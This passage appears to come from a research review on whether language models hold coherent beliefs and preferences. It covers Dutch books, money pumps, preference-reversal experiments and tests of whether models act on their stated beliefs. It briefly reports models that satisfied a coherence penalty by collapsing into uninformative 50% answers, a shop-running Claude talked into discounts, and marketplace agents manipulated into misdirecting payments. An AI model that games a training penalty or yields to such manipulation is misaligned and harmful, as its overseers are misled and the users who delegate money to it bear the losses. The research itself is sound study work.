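Andrews proposes using these measures to train models as well as test them. A developer would generate betting, budget or investment problems, collect the model's answers, and penalise the model in proportion to the Dutch book profit or the shortfall in the CCEI. The developer wouldn't need to know the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the answers are with each other. For problems that combine beliefs and spending, he constructs a third penalty, which is zero exactly when some set of probabilities and some utility function together explain all the model's investments. He writes that no one appears to have run this kind of test on language models yet.

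He recommends assigning the model one fixed role for each batch of problems, since a weather forecaster and a stock analyst needn't agree. He would also describe the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers the framing effects described earlier, in which a change of wording changes the answer.

A model can satisfy the penalty without becoming more sensible. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that searched for Dutch books. The trader's profits from negation errors fell to about a hundredth of their previous level, but in half of the training runs the models collapsed into uninformative answers. A trader who bets on pairs of a claim and its negation can't profit from a forecaster that gives both 50%. When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for poor calibration (probabilities that don't match how often events happen), the models kept their gains in coherence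 without losing accuracy. A larger model had near-zero incoherence but was almost fully confident in most answers, which a trader also can't exploit if the probabilities of each answer and its negation add up to 100%.

Andrews also warns that coherent goals can still be bad ones. A model can obey every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, and training it to be coherent would make it act on them more consistently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows a milder version of this problem. Most of the models it tested chose between portfolios almost without cycles, but their attitudes to risk differed enough to lead to different investments. An investor who picked a model for its coherence would still be accepting that model's attitude to risk.

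### From a computed loss to a real one

Every profit in this section depends on assumptions about what the model would do if offered the trade, mainly that it would buy or sell at exactly its stated probability. Andrews and Sarkar say that no one can trade against these forecasts, and that their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns.

A real bookmaker buys at one price and sells at a higher one. Suppose the model with the rain forecast paid $0.05 less than its stated probability for each ticket it bought and charged $0.05 more for each ticket it sold. It would then pay $0.55 for the rain ticket and $0.45 for the other, and the trader would make nothing. In general, a margin on every ticket reduces the trader's profit per dollar of tickets by exactly that margin, so the Dutch book profit is also the smallest margin that would protect the model. On average, Mistral Small 3.2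 would need a margin of $0.20 on each $1 ticket, while GPT-OSS-120B would need only $0.002. A margin of $0.01 would have protected GPT-OSS-120B on 94 of the 100 stock-days.

Filbry and colleagues argue that the size of a violation doesn't matter, because a trader can multiply the stakes. This holds for an agent that accepts any bet at its stated odds, but an agent that has limited money or grows suspicious of large bets will lose a limited amount. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a limit for bets that exploit how a model changes its forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance today, but its own predictions imply that after the next piece of evidence it will, on average, give 50%. If the model never bets more than it can pay, a trader can be sure of winning at most about 9% of the model's wealth.

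Their experiments used statistical models, not language models, and they call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". When a model was incoherent, data-selection rules that should have agreed often made different choices, but the loss from the disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

A computed loss can also be too low, because it covers only the questions the researcher asked, in the wording the researcher chose. A trader could look for questions or wordings that make the model lose more. In the stock experiment, each irrelevant note appeared beside all 14 questions. A trader could instead put an optimistic note beside the events it wanted to sell to the model and leave it off the ones it wanted to buy. Andrews and Sarkar didn't measure how much that would earn.

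## Trades offered to language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have offered a language model the full series of trades in a money pump and measured its losses. The nearest evidence is a mismatch between the gambles models choose and the prices they put on them, which a trader could in principle exploit with a money pump.

### Losses inferred from answers

*Dutch books and money pumps*, which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper presented at a 2025 conference on human and artificial rationality in Paris, claims that language models are directly exploitable. According to Andrews's summary, the paper says that their incoherent probabilities expose them to Dutch books and their intransitive rankings expose them to money pumps. The summary doesn't name the models or mention whether any of them accepted a trade. Anyone can construct a money pump from a circular ranking without offering it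 to the model, so this is evidence of a computed loss but not clearly of an actual one.

Several papers on Dutch books conclude that a model could be exploited without offering it bets it could refuse. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books because their probabilities can break the rules of normalization and extensionality. It reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise equivalent sentences "and so was subject to Dutch books", which is an inference from ChatGPT's answers. Filbry and colleagues checked whether a set of losing bets existed, and Andrews and Sarkar calculated how large the loss would be. The simulated trader that Dragonevskiy used in training did bet against a model, but it took the model's probabilities as prices, so the model never chose whether to accept a bet.

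### Repairing the answers

Chadwick and her co-authors also proposed a correction, which Andrews describes as post-processing, in which software changes the model's outputs but not the model itself.

A simple version for preferences would have software choose the ranking that overrules the model's answers as little as possible. Suppose a model picks A over B in 90% of answers, B over C in 80%, and C over A in 60%. Reversing the 60% preference breaks the cycle while overruling the fewest answers, so the software ranks A first, B second, and C third. It would then reject a trader's offer of C in exchange for A, even though the model would probably have accepted.

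An agent that accepts only swaps up a fixed ranking can't return to an option it has traded away, and with 500 options it pays for at most 499 swaps. This protection works even if the ranking is poor, so the user may still end up with an option that the software ranked first on little evidence. It also covers only options the software has already ranked. If a trader offers something new, the software has to rank it before responding, and if the agent can agree to deals in ordinary conversation, it may bypass the software.

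An alternative to post-processing is to train the model. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* describes Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which uses four types of logically related questions and penalises a model for answers that a bookmaker could exploit. Before this training, models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and common calibration methods didn't reduce such errors. The new method made answers more coherent than training on the squared error of forecasts did, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. This is an advantage over post-processing, which can only correct answers to questions that have been asked. But the penalty is calculated from hypothetical bets, so the result doesn't show how the trained model would respond to an actual bookmaker.

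### Choosing the safe gamble, pricing the risky one higher

In the 1970s, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose a safe gamble with a modest prize over a risky gamble with a large prize, yet put a higher price on the risky one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used 28 pairs of gambles whose average payoffs were equal or modestly different, with top prizes between about $10 and $33. In another eight pairs, one gamble was plainly better than the other. For each pair, the experimenter asked each model which gamble it preferred, what price it would sell the safe one for, and what price it would sell the risky one for. Each question went to the model in a separate call without memory. Each model answered every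 question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

The main measure is how often a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices. Suppose a model chooses the safe gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, with ties split evenly. It then chooses the safe gamble but prices the risky one higher in 0.8 × 0.65 = 52% of draws, and chooses the risky gamble but prices the safe one higher in 0.2 × 0.35 = 7%, for a total disagreement rate of 59%.

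Random variation in the answers produces some disagreement by itself, so the experimenter also calculated the lowest disagreement rate that any pairing of the answers could give with the same percentages. In the example this is 45%, the difference between 80% and 35%. The table shows averages over the four models for the main prompt format.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
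| Chose the safe gamble, priced the risky one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the risky gamble, priced the safe one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest disagreement possible | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The disagreements appear systematic, even though the 48.4% rate is close to the 50% that random answers would produce. Random answers would split the disagreements evenly between the first two rows, but these models made the first kind four to five times as often as the second. The last row also supports a systematic pattern, though less strongly than it first appears to, because with only ten answers to each question, even random answers would produce a smallest disagreement of roughly 16%.

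Reasoning reduced disagreement in all four models, most in Anthropic's and least in OpenAI's. It mainly made answers less noisy, since total disagreement fell by about 18 percentage points while the smallest possible disagreement fell by only 7. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles when probability and prize didn't conflict.

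One explanation is that a model attends more to the probability of winning when it chooses between bets, and more to the size of the prize when it prices them, because prices and prizes are both sums of money. Mr. S. similarly weighs rank in one comparison and salary in another. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as the model imitating accounts of preference reversals in its training text.

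### Turning the reversal into trades

A preference reversal is a preference cycle if we count a sum of money as one of the options. Suppose a safe gamble gives a 90% chance of $10 and a risky one gives a 30% chance of $30, so each is worth $9 on average. A model chooses the safe gamble over the risky one, but the lowest price it would accept is $8.50 for the safe gamble and $10 for the risky one. Its choice and prices together imply that it prefers the risky gamble to $9, $9 to the safe gamble, and the safe gamble to the risky one.

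These numbers are invented, but they show how a trader would use answers like those in the experiment.

| Trade | Agent holds afterwards | Change in its money |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Risky gamble | $0 |
| Swaps the risky gamble for the safe one | Safe gamble | $0 |
| Sells the safe gamble for $8.50 | Nothing | +$8.50 |
| Buys the risky gamble for $10 | Risky gamble | −$1.50 |

The agent has its first gamble back but has lost $1.50 because of the gap between its two prices, even though it paid no fee. The trades all happen before anyone plays the gambles, so the loss doesn't depend on luck.

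The last trade is doubtful because the experiment asked only for selling prices, and an agent that would sell a gamble for $10 might not buy it for $10. The pump works only if the agent will pay more for the risky gamble than it asks for the safe one. People usually ask more when selling than they offer when buying, which would protect them, but the small models that Tak and colleagues tested offered more when buying than they asked when selling. If the four larger models behave the same way, the pump is easier to run than the table suggests.

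A trader who makes each offer in a fresh call could complete the round about a quarter of the time when the agent uses the highest reasoning setting. This assumes the agent buys at its stated selling price and accepts a swap whenever it would choose the other gamble. The figure is a slight overestimate, because the experimenter counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties and split them evenly. If the agent refuses the last trade, the trader has paid $8.50 and holds both gambles, so the profit is no longer certain.

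The swap might also fail because the agent would have to give up a gamble it owns, which the main format doesn't test. One of the three prompt formats described the choice in terms of ownership, which is closer to a real offer, and models were inconsistent there too. But they only answered questions about an owned gamble and didn't have to give it up.

### A student who noticed

Lichtenstein tried a version of this pump on a male college student, and the transcript provides information that a calculation can't. The student had considered these two gambles, each played for points.

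| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 |
| Lose | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 |
| Average payoff | 385 points | 386 points |
| His bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

He had chosen Bet B all three times. Lichtenstein sold him Bet A for 550 points, the price he had just confirmed. She then offered to trade him Bet B for Bet A, and he accepted because Bet B was "a sure thing". He then remarked that he was losing money. She offered 401 points for Bet B, one more than his own price, and he sold it, which left him where he had started but 149 points poorer.

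Nearly all of the loss came from his bid of 550 for Bet A, which was 165 points above the bet's average payoff. His bid of 400 for Bet B was only 14 points above its average payoff. The choice that made him look inconsistent was harmless in itself, because the two bets have almost the same average payoff.

The student laughed and asked how many times they were going to go through this. Lichtenstein pointed out that he could escape the cycle by cutting his price for Bet A to 399 points or less, or by choosing Bet A over Bet B. He was unwilling to cut the price because Bet A was worth more than that to him, and unwilling to choose Bet A because he would be happier playing Bet B. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something, but he ended the interview still preferring the bet that he priced lower.

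An agent can recognize a money pump while keeping the preferences that make the pump possible. A model that refuses the second round is tracking its money, but its preferences may still be inconsistent. Reversals in a model's separate answers also don't show that it would pay more than once.

Other experiments suggest that people learn in markets to remove the inconsistency itself. In one, people bid for gambles in an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. They showed the usual reversals in the first round, with or without real money at stake, but after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices. People who priced the gambles without an auction began in much the same way but ended with different results, so repetition alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike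 Experimental Settings*, also reported that reversals became less common in settings that resemble a market. In a later experiment, people who watched a series of gambles played out before making any decisions did not show the reversals.

A person carries such lessons from one trade to the next, but a language model does so only if the earlier trades are still in its prompt or the developer trains it on them. If each offer came in a fresh call, a model could receive Lichtenstein's first offer a hundred times with no record of its earlier losses. Models have one advantage over the student, since their training data probably described money pumps and they might recognise a textbook example.

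### Bets that don't follow beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested models on a betting market and found that they often didn't bet in the direction of their beliefs. For instance, a model would be doing this if it put the chance of rain at 70% but paid $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, since by its own estimate the ticket is worth $0.30.

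A model that pays $0.60 for a ticket on rain and $0.50 for one on no rain, where the winning ticket pays $1, is certain to lose $0.10. Buying only the ticket on no rain is a bad bet but not a Dutch book, because on a dry day the model wins $0.50 and the trader loses the same amount. The loss computed from a model's stated beliefs could therefore be too high if its bets differ from those beliefs. It could also be too low, since a trader might find inconsistencies among the bets that don't appear among the beliefs.

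Pal and colleagues also found that, after seeing new evidence, models gave probabilities that differed from the correct update of their earlier ones by up to 30% on average. Both problems appeared in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the tasks, so accuracy and calibration don't guarantee sensible bets.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, found a closer match between beliefs and actions. They gave models patient descriptions and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition. In a separate context, they asked the same models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and each model saw every case five times.

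Their first test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs different kinds of mistake. If a model's decision depends only on the probability it reports, plus some random variation, then the patient's true condition should not help predict the decision once the reported probability is known. If a model reports 40% for both a group of sick patients and a group of healthy ones, but diagnoses the condition more often in the sick group, it must be using information that the 40% doesn't contain.

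All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict form of this test. To see how serious the failures were, the researchers trained a program to predict each model's decisions from its reported probabilities, and measured how much the predictions improved when the program was also given the true condition.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
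|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Crying | 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Fever | 12.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 22.8% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% | 12.3% | −2.4% |

An improvement of zero would mean that the reported probability contains everything relevant to the decision. With more reasoning, the improvement for GPT-5 was closer to zero on all four tasks. Part of the remaining improvement could come from a model responding directly to a feature of the patient, such as age, for reasons unrelated to the probability of disease. When the researchers allowed for this, the improvement usually shrank, but it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

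The second test checks whether a model diagnoses the condition more often, relative to ruling it out, when it reports a higher probability. Only one combination of model and condition, Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, showed significant reversals. Reversals were more common in choices that involved declining to decide, where DeepSeek R1 showed them in up to 30% of comparisons. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none in any comparison.

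Yamin and colleagues' models therefore acted roughly as their stated beliefs implied, while Pal and colleagues' models often bet against theirs. A diagnosis follows directly from a high probability of disease, but a good bet depends on comparing the probability with a price. A model that thinks rain is likely should still bet against it if the ticket costs too much. This difference between the tasks may matter for trading, because a model with clear beliefs could still fail to compare them with the price.

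The medical study also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent, using the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning one more fact. Models often broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose actions best matched their beliefs didn't necessarily have the most coherent beliefs. A Dutch-book score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will act in a single decision. No money was at stake in any of these cases, and the answers didn't affect any patient's condition.

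### Agents that run shops

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that when someone delegates purchases to a model, that person bears the losses from any money pump. Agents that buy and sell do lose money, but so far for simpler reasons.

Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which customer agents buy from business agents. Models there tended to accept the first offer without properly comparing it with later ones, and dishonest sellers could manipulate some of them into sending payments to the wrong place.

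The metal cube sales look a little like a money pump, because the shop bought the cubes, sold them for less, and was left with no cubes and less money. But they would show a preference cycle only if the loss came from the model's preferences. A shopkeeper that wants a profit but sells below cost has made a pricing mistake or lost track of the cost. Better bookkeeping would prevent that loss, but it wouldn't help an agent that knew what it had paid and still preferred each new trade.

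| Source of the loss | What happens | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor pricing | The agent buys for $100 and sells for $80 without checking the cost | A record of costs |
| Persuasion | A customer argues the agent into an $80 price | A rule against discounts |
| Hasty buying | The agent takes the first kayak at $100 when another seller asks $80 | Comparing offers |
| Missing information | The seller hides a leak in the kayak | An inspection |
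| Preference cycle | The agent pays for each of three swaps and ends with the kayak it had | A single ranking of the options |

An agent that has been persuaded to change its preferences can look like one with cyclic preferences. If one customer talks a shop into valuing a kayak at $80 on Monday and another talks it up to $100 on Tuesday, the shop's preferences have changed but needn't be circular. A real shop's records seldom show whether its preferences changed or were circular, because the prices, customers and arguments all change together.

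Controlled markets remove some of this confusion. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models traded an asset whose underlying value they could work out. People in these markets often bid the price far above that value until it crashes, but the models mostly traded close to the value. This is evidence that models can trade sensibly when an asset has a single value they can work out. It reveals little about preference cycles, because a trader who can only exchange one asset for money can't be led around a cycle of options.

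### What a sound test needs

A convincing test would start with options on which the model's preferences form a cycle, but these are hard to identify because random answers can also produce apparent cycles. If a researcher asks about every pair of 500 options ten times, a model that answers at random will produce about 6,800 triples in which at least eight of the ten answers on each pair fit the same cycle. The researcher should therefore ask again about the strongest candidates and keep only those whose cycle reappears in the new answers.

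Software would track the model's holdings and money, carry out each trade it accepts, and let it refuse. If the instructions tell the model to maximise the user's money, it can calculate that every paid swap is a mistake, and the test measures its arithmetic rather than its preferences. If they don't explain what the money is for, the model has no reason to care about the fee. One solution is to tell the model that the user will keep both the final option and the remaining money, without saying how to weigh one against the other.

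Every offer should state a fee, even when the fee is zero. The researcher can start at zero, to see whether the model will trade around the cycle at all, and raise the fee until it stops. Only the amount should change in the prompt, because otherwise a change in wording could explain the refusal.

The offers should arrive in one conversation, so that the agent can see its earlier trades. A second version with each offer in a separate call would show how much seeing those trades protects the agent. A loss counts as exploitation only if the trader knows no more than the agent, which is the condition in Rabinowicz's account of a clever bookie. A third version should therefore announce all the offers at the start. Gustafsson accepts that an agent that looks ahead can escape the standard money pump, so this version would need one of the pumps designed for such agents.

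Researchers should count a net loss only when the model ends with the option it started with and less money. For example, an agent might pay $1 for each swap from A to C to B and back to A. If it stops at C, it has paid for something it preferred. If it stops at B, it has $2 less and holds an option it likes less than A, which is a loss by its own preferences but not a completed pump. Researchers should total these cases separately. They should also include conversations in which the model loses nothing when they calculate the average loss, because ten losses of $3 in a thousand conversations average only three cents per conversation. Letting the trader continue for many rounds would show whether the model stops after one, as Lichtenstein's student wanted to.

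Finally, the test needs a baseline, because some agents complete a losing round without having circular preferences. They may make random errors or tend to agree to whatever anyone proposes. The researcher can simulate these agents and give them the same three offers. Reversing the direction of each trade also helps, because an agent with circular preferences should refuse the reversed offers. The table gives the chance that each agent accepts all three offers and pays $3, assuming its answers are independent and the fee doesn't affect them.

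| Agent | Offers follow the circle | Offers run the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences, followed 90% of the time | 73% | 0.1% |
| One ranking, followed 90% of the time | 8% | 0.9% |
| Accepts 90% of all offers | 73% | 73% |
| Flips a coin | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Without the second column, the agreeable agent would look the same as the cyclic one. This matters for chat models because developers train them to be helpful, and they may accept a polite offer for that reason alone.

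The number of conversations needed depends on how consistently the model follows its preferences. If it follows its preference cycle 90% of the time, about ten conversations with it and ten with the control agent that follows one ranking would usually be enough to tell them apart. At 60%, the model would complete the cycle of trades 22% of the time and the control 14%, so the researcher would need about 440 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
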